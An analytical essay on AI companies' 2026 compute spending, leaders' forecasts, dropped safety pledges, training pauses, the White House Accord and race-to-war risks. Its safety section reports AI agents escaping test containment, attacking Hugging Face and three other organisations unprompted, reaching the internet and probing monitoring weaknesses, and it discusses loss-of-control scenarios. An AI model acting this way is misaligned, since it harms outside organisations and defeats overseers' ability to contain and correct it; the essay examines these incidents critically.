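Anthropic's eightyfold growth was an annualized rate for a single quarter, so its revenue exceeded the tenfold plan by roughly 70%, not by a factor of eight. Growing eightyfold in a year means roughly tripling each quarter, while growing tenfold means rising by 78% each quarter. Blockport's *Anthropic Says 80x Growth After Taking Over Colossus 1* puts the company's annualized revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025. By the end of March, it would have been about $16 billion on the tenfold plan, and at the faster rate it was about $27 billion.

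The plan was quite accurate over the whole year. The $81 billion of annualized revenue in Parekh's comparison is nine times Anthropic's level at the end of 2025. But revenue comes only from customers Anthropic could serve, so demand may have been higher.

Anthropic had also chosen in advance to accept some of the shortage. In February Amodei told Patel that the computing power Anthropic had bought "won't capture the full 10x a year". That doesn't quite match his statement in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth. Presumably he forecast tenfold growth and deliberately bought somewhat less computing power than that growth would require.

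The error looks reasonable, because Anthropic must have ordered much of its capacity for early 2026 in 2024 or early 2025, when its revenue was around a tenth as large or less. Outside forecasters made the same mistake. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its survey for 2025 were about right on AI's test results but underestimated revenue growth.

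To get more capacity quickly, Anthropic took over Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 chips that a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, had built for its own models. This suggests that developers lose less money by misjudging capacity when they make different mistakes, because a company with too many machines can rent them to a company with too few. Losses would be far larger if every developer overestimated demand at once, since nobody would want the spare machines.

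Amodei suspects that some competitors are taking this risk without understanding it. He told Patel that they seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet", and accused them of spending because it "sounds cool". He didn't name them, and he was explaining to a sceptical interviewer why Anthropic spent less than others, so his remarks are weak evidence about what those companies know.

### The spending plans of 2026

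Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft own much of the computing power that AI developers use. In January 2026, their spending plans for the year came to at least $640 billion. By October, the total was $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table compares those plans with the companies' third-quarter results. The cash flow figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Free cash flow is the money left after capital spending.

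| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October | Free cash flow, third quarter | Growth in cloud revenue over a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | −$33.5bn | 39% |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | −$9.1bn | 103% |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | −$2.1bn | Not reported |
| Microsoft | At least $140bn (estimate) | $170bn | +$18.6bn | 48% |

The three companies that rent out computing power are selling a great deal of it. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion between July and October, but it did so because suppliers were late, not because it had too few customers. So the capacity these companies have already built doesn't look excessive. Current sales are weaker evidence about the data centres they are paying for now, many of which will open in 2027 or later.

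The demand also comes partly from developers making the same bet. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to use up to five gigawatts of Amazon's capacity, and another 3.5 gigawatts from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. If Anthropic has overestimated its customers' demand, Amazon and Google have probably overestimated how much capacity Anthropic will need.

Until recently the four companies could pay for a large mistake out of their own income. In the first nine months of 2025, their operating cash flow exceeded their capital spending by $144 billion. In the same months of 2026 the two were almost equal, at $498 billion and $497 billion, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. For 2027 Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion, about $163 billion more than they can cover from their own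 cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Idle machines are a greater risk for a company that borrows to build, which weakens the case for buying generously. The big companies are still much safer than Anthropic was, but the difference is shrinking.

The largest technology companies lost nearly $900 billion of market value after their October results. Alphabet accounted for more than half of that, but it had also missed analysts' forecasts and its search business had slowed, so investors' nervousness about AI spending may not explain the whole fall.

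In November 2025 Altman spoke of OpenAI commitments worth $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing power by 2030, and more than $280 billion of revenue in that year. To reach that revenue from about $70 billion in autumn 2026, OpenAI would need to grow by roughly 41% a year. That rate looks modest because OpenAI recently more than tripled its revenue within a year, though growth usually slows as companies get larger.

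Companies' forecasts can each be plausible even when they cannot all come true. If three developers each build for half of the market, they build one and a half times what the market needs, even if they all predict its size correctly. Players in Camerer and Lovallo's experiment made a similar mistake when they forgot that their opponents had also volunteered for a test of skill. Companies can partly check whether their forecasts conflict, because their rivals announce most of their spending.

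Amodei estimated that the AI industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and tripling the amount every year, which would lead to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. That is more than half of the average electricity output of the United States. At his price of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, that capacity would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. He finds it hard to imagine that AI won't bring in trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. If he is wrong by three years, much of that capacity would have no paying customers. But he was extending a trend, and companies can still decide not to buy capacity they haven't ordered, so the figures are better read as a warning about the trend than as a plan.

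### What executives predicted

Several people keep records of AI forecasts, but nobody seems to have graded all the predictions made by the heads of the leading companies. The blogger jessicata collects forecasts each year and grades those that have come due. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she graded eleven forecasts about 2025. Eight expected too much progress, one was partly right, her own was too cautious, and only the one by the AI sceptic Gary Marcus was fully right. She warns that people who make bold claims about the near future are more likely to be optimists.

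Two of the eleven predictions came from heads of AI companies. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which she graded as mostly false. He later said that it might happen in 2025 and would happen in 2026 "for sure". A prediction that is postponed a year at a time may eventually come true, but a company that planned around each earlier date would have been wrong every time.

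Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. jessicata graded this as false, though her readers disagreed about what he had meant. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its models had written more than 80% of the code it adopted in May. So even at Anthropic his forecast was at least eight months too early, but he was right about the direction, and dismissing the forecast altogether would have been a larger mistake.

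Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 failed predictions by 30 people. Musk made six of them, and Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg made two each. Because the list leaves out successes, it can't show whether Musk is a worse forecaster or just makes more forecasts. For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own predictions and counted 33 as fully right and 13 as partly right. Although the report graded itself, it chose the questions before the answers were known.

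Published forecasts probably lean towards early dates. The research group AI Impacts suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Executives also have a fundraising motive for predicting early dates. But experts outside the companies have had to move their own forecasts earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date in a large survey of experts moved 13 years closer, to 2047, in one year. At least one of those two estimates must have been far off, so an executive who ignored the experts' earlier consensus was not obviously being foolish.

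A wrong forecast becomes a strategic mistake only if the company acts on it, and companies don't always act on what their leaders say in public. Amodei told Patel he thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would match "a country of geniuses" within one to three years. Patel asked why Anthropic then wasn't buying every chip it could get. Amodei answered that revenue might arrive several years after the technology, and that being wrong by one year could ruin the company. Patel thought Anthropic was buying as if it expected trillions in revenue in about ten years, but Amodei denied this. Both could be partly right, because a developer that fears bankruptcy will buy cautiously even if it believes its boldest forecast.

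## Safety commitments, incidents and pauses in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each unilaterally paused some of their work more than once, although in February Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to do so. In a simple prisoner's dilemma, neither company would have slowed down unless something made its rivals slow down too. The pauses are better evidence of what the companies believe than their executives' forecasts are, because a company gives something up when it holds back a model.

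### Two promises to stop

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. It therefore promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

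In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this clause amounts to a promise of low enmity. A team that values a careful rival's success almost as much as its own has little reason to cut safety to win. But OpenAI decides whether the clause applies, and it would have to conclude that a rival was ahead, careful and likely to succeed soon. OpenAI and Anthropic are about level, so OpenAI can truthfully say that nobody is clearly ahead. The clause is therefore least likely to apply in a close race, where the temptation to cut corners can be greatest.

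Anthropic made a broader promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

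That argument works best for a disaster that another company will cause if Anthropic doesn't, as in the game with the threshold p*. It is weaker for harm that Anthropic's own systems might do. If Anthropic's agents broke into another company's computers, a pause would have prevented the break-in regardless of what OpenAI did.

Critics took the change as evidence that the promise had never been worth much. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz covers complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin objects to the loss of the unilateral commitments and to a second, weaker framework that Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy. He says this framework sets no binding rules for models that Anthropic uses only internally. The omission is serious if a model can do damage before its release.

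Anthropic could have foreseen the problem in 2023, when it already had strong rivals that had promised nothing similar. It had partly foreseen it by 2024, when its policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. The original plan may still have been a sensible gamble. OpenAI and Google published safety frameworks within about eight months, so the promise may have encouraged rivals to write rules, even if it didn't get them to accept a similar duty to stop. Dropping the promise in 2026 could have been a correct response to rivals. But making it unconditional looks like an avoidable error, since a promise that depended on what rivals did would have been easier to keep and to believe.

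*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, reports that in June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. The post called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that at least one rival would never slow down. If the race is a stag hunt, in which each company would prefer to slow down as long as the others do, such a pledge could work if all the companies made it and could check on one another. Without a way to check, a single company that distrusts the others will keep going, which releases the rest from their pledges.

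### What the companies assumed about their safeguards

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI had assumed that its test environment would contain them. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that the company responded by pausing parts of its frontier development.

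A second failure followed in September, when an OpenAI configuration error gave a research model limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it and stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. According to its review, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, further tests had found unknown weaknesses "that required repairs". OpenAI also said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

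The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that affected monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

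At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic had assumed that the tests would not reach anyone else's systems. It wrote to Congress that the setup was mainly to blame and that the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals (goals that conflict with what the developers want). Calvin notes that Anthropic later backed away from this position. That mattered more than admitting the setup was faulty, because a company that blames the setup will repair it but may leave the model unchanged.

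The September failure at OpenAI is harder to excuse than the July one because the company knew by then what its agents might do. A repeated failure doesn't prove carelessness, though, since faults can survive repeated reviews. As a hypothetical example, if a system has 20 hidden faults and each review has an 80% chance of finding any given one, there is a 56% chance that at least one remains after two reviews. But a company that understood this would not have relied on containment alone after July, and would have run its most capable agents only where a failure could do little harm.

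### Why the errors came so close together

Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. The cluster could have several explanations.

The leading companies' models are so close in ability that they probably became able to defeat weak containment within months of each other. The companies also test their models in similar ways, so they could easily share a false assumption.

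The incidents may seem clustered partly because companies disclosed them around the same time. Anthropic disclosed incidents dating from April about two weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems, and OpenAI afterwards found more cases by searching its records. If one company's scandal prompts others to check their records, old errors will come to light together.

The companies' critics prefer to blame competition. Homeland Security News Wire contrasts AI with biology, where scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference helped keep DNA research from outpacing knowledge of its safety, and says that commercial rivals rarely hold back. Haste probably did contribute, but OpenAI's two training pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, totaled 25 days. If OpenAI could have made the same repairs before July in about that time, rushing saved it very little time and led to a public scandal.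 That looks more like a miscalculation than a correct response to rivals. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a company knows where to look for problems after an incident.

### What they held back

M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in August to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Siegler added that the AI companies had no formal agreement, so nothing stopped one of them from overtaking the others. The table lists the main pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic.

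| Company | What it held back | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | About 4 months, February to June |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | 2 weeks, in the summer |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Anthropic | First stage of training for its next model | At least 6 weeks, November to January |
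| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to develop more capable ones | 14 days each time |

Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within the limits people had set for it in internal tests. Anthropic also halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills in August and suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees,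 according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). Smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up for some of the delay.

The 14-day rule is less restrictive than it seems. For two weeks, Anthropic can't use its newest model to help build a more capable one, but it can apparently still use older models, so it loses only the newest model's advantage over them. That loss could become large if each model is much better at research than the last. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has not imposed one that long on itself.

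### The calls to slow down

The first pressure to slow down came from inside the companies. Employees had published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* before Amodei began using the phrase. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Two days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was leaving Anthropic because both companies were gambling with people's lives. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon left before his stock options vested, so he had less reason than most to say what suited the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

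Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed that weekend. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

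Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised to let in independent evaluators, as Anthropic had. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

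Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, according to ETV Bharat. He implied that the industry didn't need a common slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. The example partly supports him, since Meta didn't need an agreement to delay that model, but it doesn't show that Meta could have waited for a year.

President Donald Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both rejected Amodei's call for slower development. Bessent said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times saw it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. If the Global Times reflected Chinese leaders' views, Amodei's request for tighter chip controls made his call for a slowdown look insincere to them.

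Some critics think a few weeks is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the danger very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the extra time would have to come from an agreement with China. He wants a pause now, partly to show China that America is serious, and would resume at the slowest safe pace only if negotiations failed. The disagreement depends mostly on how long safety work will take. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, American companies could get some of that time from their lead. Their lead would be too short if the work takes ten years.

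Any agreement would also need something to measure. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Pachocki had proposed in November using perplexity to coordinate a slowdown. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had changed over time and asked others to do the same. In principle, companies could agree to limit how much their models' perplexity falls each year.

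Perplexity has weaknesses as a measure, though. The companies would all have to test on the same text, and none of them could have trained on it. Perplexity also mainly reflects pretraining, while much of what makes AI agents dangerous comes from later training, where they learn by trial and error to complete tasks. A company could therefore keep its promise on perplexity and still build much more capable agents.

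### Why a company might pause alone

The pauses don't fit the simplest prisoner's dilemma, but they do fit a slightly more realistic one. Suppose a two-week pause costs a company 1 unit of profit and lets it repair a fault that would otherwise have a 10% chance of causing an incident costing 30. The pause avoids an expected loss of 3, so the company gains 2 by pausing, whatever its rivals do. If a six-month pause costs 13 and repairs the same fault, the company ends up 10 worse off, unless its rivals pause too. A company can therefore have good reason to pause for repairs even if it is trapped in a race over the long run.

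OpenAI's training pauses fit this description well. So does part of Anthropic's delay, because stolen weights would hurt Anthropic's business and could help its competitors. These pauses are weak evidence that a company will give up its own advantage to protect everyone else.

The timing is consistent with the companies having changed their beliefs about the danger. OpenAI paused after each incident. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That should worry anyone who fears that safety work can't keep up. Moving more than 100 people to safety work is also expensive and not very visible, which suggests a sincere change of mind more than a bid for publicity. But many researchers had warned for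 years that capable agents might do this sort of thing. If it took a public attack to convince the companies, their earlier confidence may have been an avoidable error.

Public and legal pressure rose at the same time. Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, opened an investigation into several AI companies. In November, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). A company under investigation has a reason to show that it has stopped whatever caused the harm. Pressure explains OpenAI's pauses better than Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos, most of which came before the summer's scandals. Pressure also doesn't always encourage restraint. The FTC's chairman has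 warned companies against using safety to lobby for rules that would protect them from competition, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

The most cynical reading is that Anthropic's motives were commercial. It sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising about $81 billion, and Amodei announced the six-week delay 11 days later. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic's commercial products appeared on schedule, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models ten days before the share sale. Anthropic has said it is holding back the general release of further frontier models until it can detect misuse better, but it alone decides when its detection is good enough.

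The delay was probably real, and even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay as a risk to investors in its prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement could have legal consequences. That earlier disclosure also makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay for the November essay, though the company may well have chosen a convenient moment to publicise it.

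Anthropic may also have had a practical reason to wait. It was short of computing power for much of 2026, and postponing a training run could have freed chips to serve customers. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the delay was a smaller sacrifice than it appears. Anthropic could help settle the question by disclosing how it used the reserved chips during the delay.

Some decisions are hard to explain by commercial motives. Anthropic withheld Mythos for four months and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though both could have brought in revenue. Martin reports that Altman also said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. In Anthropic's defence, Amodei has listed several other decisions that he says were costly, including the company's refusal to sell to firms under Chinese control. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) also mentions this refusal. Mowshowitz accepts that these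 decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations left Anthropic no choice in several cases.

A company can also have both sincere and commercial reasons to adopt a safety practice. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on this. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says that after a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company can partly make up for what it loses by pausing by attracting better researchers. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would exaggerate the effect. Competition for researchers could spread short pauses and outside audits through the industry, but it is less likely to spread a long pause, because many researchers want to work on the best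 models.

The pauses need more than one explanation. Repair and legal exposure explain most of what OpenAI did with its training runs, while changed beliefs seem necessary to explain why Anthropic moved so many people to safety work. The companies' lobbying could help show whether they acted out of belief or convenience, because a company that truly wanted its rivals to slow down would support laws that bound it as well. New York legislator Alex Bores, quoted by Curi and colleagues, complains that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei asks for binding rules, but a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law, and critics said it set a very high bar for blocking a dangerous model.

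### Whether the companies that paused lost ground

Amodei said in October that by holding back Mythos, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the clearest claim of a loss, but he made it while defending the company's record, and a large sacrifice supported his argument. Even if Anthropic lost a lead, it remained one of the leading developers, and its revenue grew about ninefold in 2026.

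OpenAI's pauses had even less noticeable effect. It replaced the shelved model with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found the new model intelligent but in many ways less useful than its predecessor, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. There is little reason to blame a few weeks of pauses for that, since models can get worse at some things for many reasons.

Google was the busiest developer that autumn and perhaps the one that most clearly benefited. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz called the feedback on Neon remarkably positive. But quality problems had kept Google from releasing a flagship model that summer, so it would probably have caught up somewhat even if nobody had paused.

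Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. This is weak evidence that investors approved, because the shares were joining a widely followed index that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The rise does suggest that investors weren't alarmed. AI shares had fallen in September, when Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Investors may have seen one company's six-week delay as a minor expense, but an industry-wide slowdown as a threat to demand for chips and data centres.

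The pauses were also too short for much to go wrong. If METR is right that Anthropic is moving twice as fast as a year ago, even a complete six-week stop would leave it with about 77% more progress over a year than at the old speed. In Gan's model, losing six weeks of a three-month lead would lower a company's chance of winning by only two or three percentage points, assuming a roughly linear relationship. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, which is true of the ranking at any given moment but probably exaggerates the effect on who wins.

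The full effect of the pretraining delay will only appear in 2027, when the model would otherwise have come out. Anthropic argued in February that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful companies. The pauses since then show that this argument didn't apply to short stops, but it could still be correct for long ones, because nobody has tested a pause of six months or a year. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic has also said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei contradicted this in his November essay, where he conceded that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

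### What became of the White House Accord

On 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company will monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the audits. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

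The companies and the government were still working on it in December. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will have an internal team and an outside auditor, and will announce how it will introduce its controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls.
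- Also by 31 January, it "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review whether it is complying.

These dates make it easier to see whether a company has broken its word. But each company writes its own minimum standards and chooses its own auditor, so a company could satisfy the Accord with little effort by setting standards it already meets.

The Accord deals with carelessness rather than speed. It could have made the summer's incidents less likely, because an auditor might have questioned the assumption that the test environments were sealed. But it doesn't limit how fast companies may train models, and it doesn't provide for sharing the audits with rivals. Under Fudenberg and Koh's model, it therefore gives a company little new reason to trust that others are holding back.

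Embedded evaluators have access similar to that of employees, so they could in principle confirm a delay like Anthropic's. Anthropic has begun working with them, and OpenAI has announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluation. For now, Anthropic's rivals mostly have to take its word for when its next training run was due to start and why it hasn't started.

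## How developers' errors could raise the risk of conflict or catastrophe

Anthropic's rivals mostly have to take its word that it has delayed a training run, and foreign governments have even less evidence. They see a company's announcements, its data centres and whatever their spies can find. They can also respond in ways that a rival company can't, such as with sanctions, sabotage or missiles. An error that would only lose money in a commercial race could therefore become dangerous if a government acted on it.

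### From a boast to a war

A company that wants investors has reason to exaggerate how powerful its technology will be. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains five papers on the dangers of an AGI race, commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one, the political scientist Karl Mueller warns the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI, because an insecure rival may believe the claims. He adds that the American government has little influence over such claims compared with companies and individuals who want to encourage investment.

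Some executives talk about AI in military terms. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote Amodei's 2024 proposal that democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They think such statements give China and Russia clear reason to worry. Amodei was describing a hope, not claiming that Anthropic already had such a lead, but that distinction may not reassure Chinese military planners.

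A worried government might speed up its own programme. The best evidence for this is how the United States responded to Khrushchev's boasts during the missile gap. In AI there are only hints of it, such as Chinese officials taking more interest in DeepSeek after its success alarmed Washington.

The government might also steal what it thinks it lacks. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote another of the papers, mentions reports that a hacker broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national stole trade secrets from Google. Theft is therefore a real problem, but it hardly depends on exaggerated claims of a lead, since a real lead is an even better reason to steal.

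Claims about sabotage so far rest mostly on argument. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the United States and China as players in a game played once. Both economies would grow most if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Mueller points out that states have used or considered nearly every method of sabotage against nuclear programmes, from cyberattacks to assassination, but he gives no example of a state attacking another's AI programme. He also thinks China might prefer to let the Americans go first and then copy them, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive.

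The last step, from sabotage to war, is the least certain. Mueller expects wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because everyone can see how much they would lose. Small attacks that the attacker can deny are harder to deter, and they can escalate. As an invented example, suppose a boast has a 50% chance of alarming a rival government, an alarmed government has a 10% chance of attempting sabotage, and sabotage has a 10% chance of leading to war. The boast then has a 0.5% chance of leading to war, and ten such boasts have about a 5% chance if each alarms the rival independently. Even an unlikely chain of events can therefore deserve attention when companies make such claims every few months.

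### Accidents and self-fulfilling fears

Developers' overconfidence in their control of AI agents could lead to danger more directly. There is strong evidence of such overconfidence, because in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic wrongly assumed that their tests couldn't reach other organisations' computers. If similar agents in an American data centre broke into a Chinese ministry's computers, investigators in Beijing might trace the attack correctly and still not know whether it was an accident or a deliberate operation passed off as one.

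Brundage worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other before people understand what is happening. He compares it to the stock market's flash crash of 2010, which makes the mechanism believable, although that crash involved trading programs rather than military systems. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. That evidence comes from a time when people made the decisions, so it becomes less reassuring as governments automate more of them.

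If a developer lost control of a sufficiently capable system, the accident could also be catastrophic without any government reacting to it. Nobody has observed such a disaster. The incidents of 2026 show that developers can misjudge how well their systems are contained, but they do not show that developers would be unable to regain control.

Belief in a race can also create one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that US-associated actors have constructed and promoted nearly all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. There is good evidence that American companies and officials have spread the story, but much less that China has changed its plans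 in response. American policy has also been inconsistent, since a government determined to win would hardly have let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China.

Some false beliefs may reduce the risk of war. The same paper suggests that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. Convincing them that superintelligence is possible could therefore reduce the risk of losing control but increase the risk of war.

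### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against a US race to superintelligence using two assumptions that they attribute to its supporters. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which means that it would have to undermine even an opponent's nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They don't defend either assumption, but argue that if both are true, racing leads to three dangers.

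The first danger is war, because a rational government that expected another country to gain a decisive advantage would have reason to attack that country's project before it was finished. Rivals who didn't understand what superintelligence meant would have no such reason, but they wouldn't be racing either. Hiding the project would be very hard, given the data centres and electricity required. A rival that expected to win might not attack, but the race would then be so close that anyone who took time to be careful would risk losing. Espionage doesn't solve the problem, because rivals will keep up if they can steal the research and will have more reason to attack if they can't.

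The second danger is loss of control. A system able to defeat the world's armies would be disastrous if it escaped. It would also be more likely to escape, because one country could get so far ahead only through very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. The third danger is concentrated power. Whoever controlled such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.

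Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same. This threshold depends on the large reward for mutual restraint, and would rise to 50% if that reward were 3 instead of 10.

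They also give an example in which racing is still the better choice. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States doesn't. If both outcomes are equally bad, the United States does better to build. But if building also carried more than about an 11% chance of an equally disastrous war, and holding back carried none, it would do better to hold back. So the argument against racing holds only if war is fairly likely, and showing that a country has a motive for war doesn't establish that.

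James Fearon, who also contributed to the Perry World House collection, doubts that AI could give a country a decisive military advantage. He argues that even a very capable AI could not be sure of destroying a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons, because the attack would have to work the first time and nobody could test it properly. Even if a country somehow built a perfect missile defence, its enemies could smuggle bombs in as criminals smuggle drugs. If he is right, governments that know it have much less reason to race or attack, but those that don't may risk war over an advantage that nobody can obtain.

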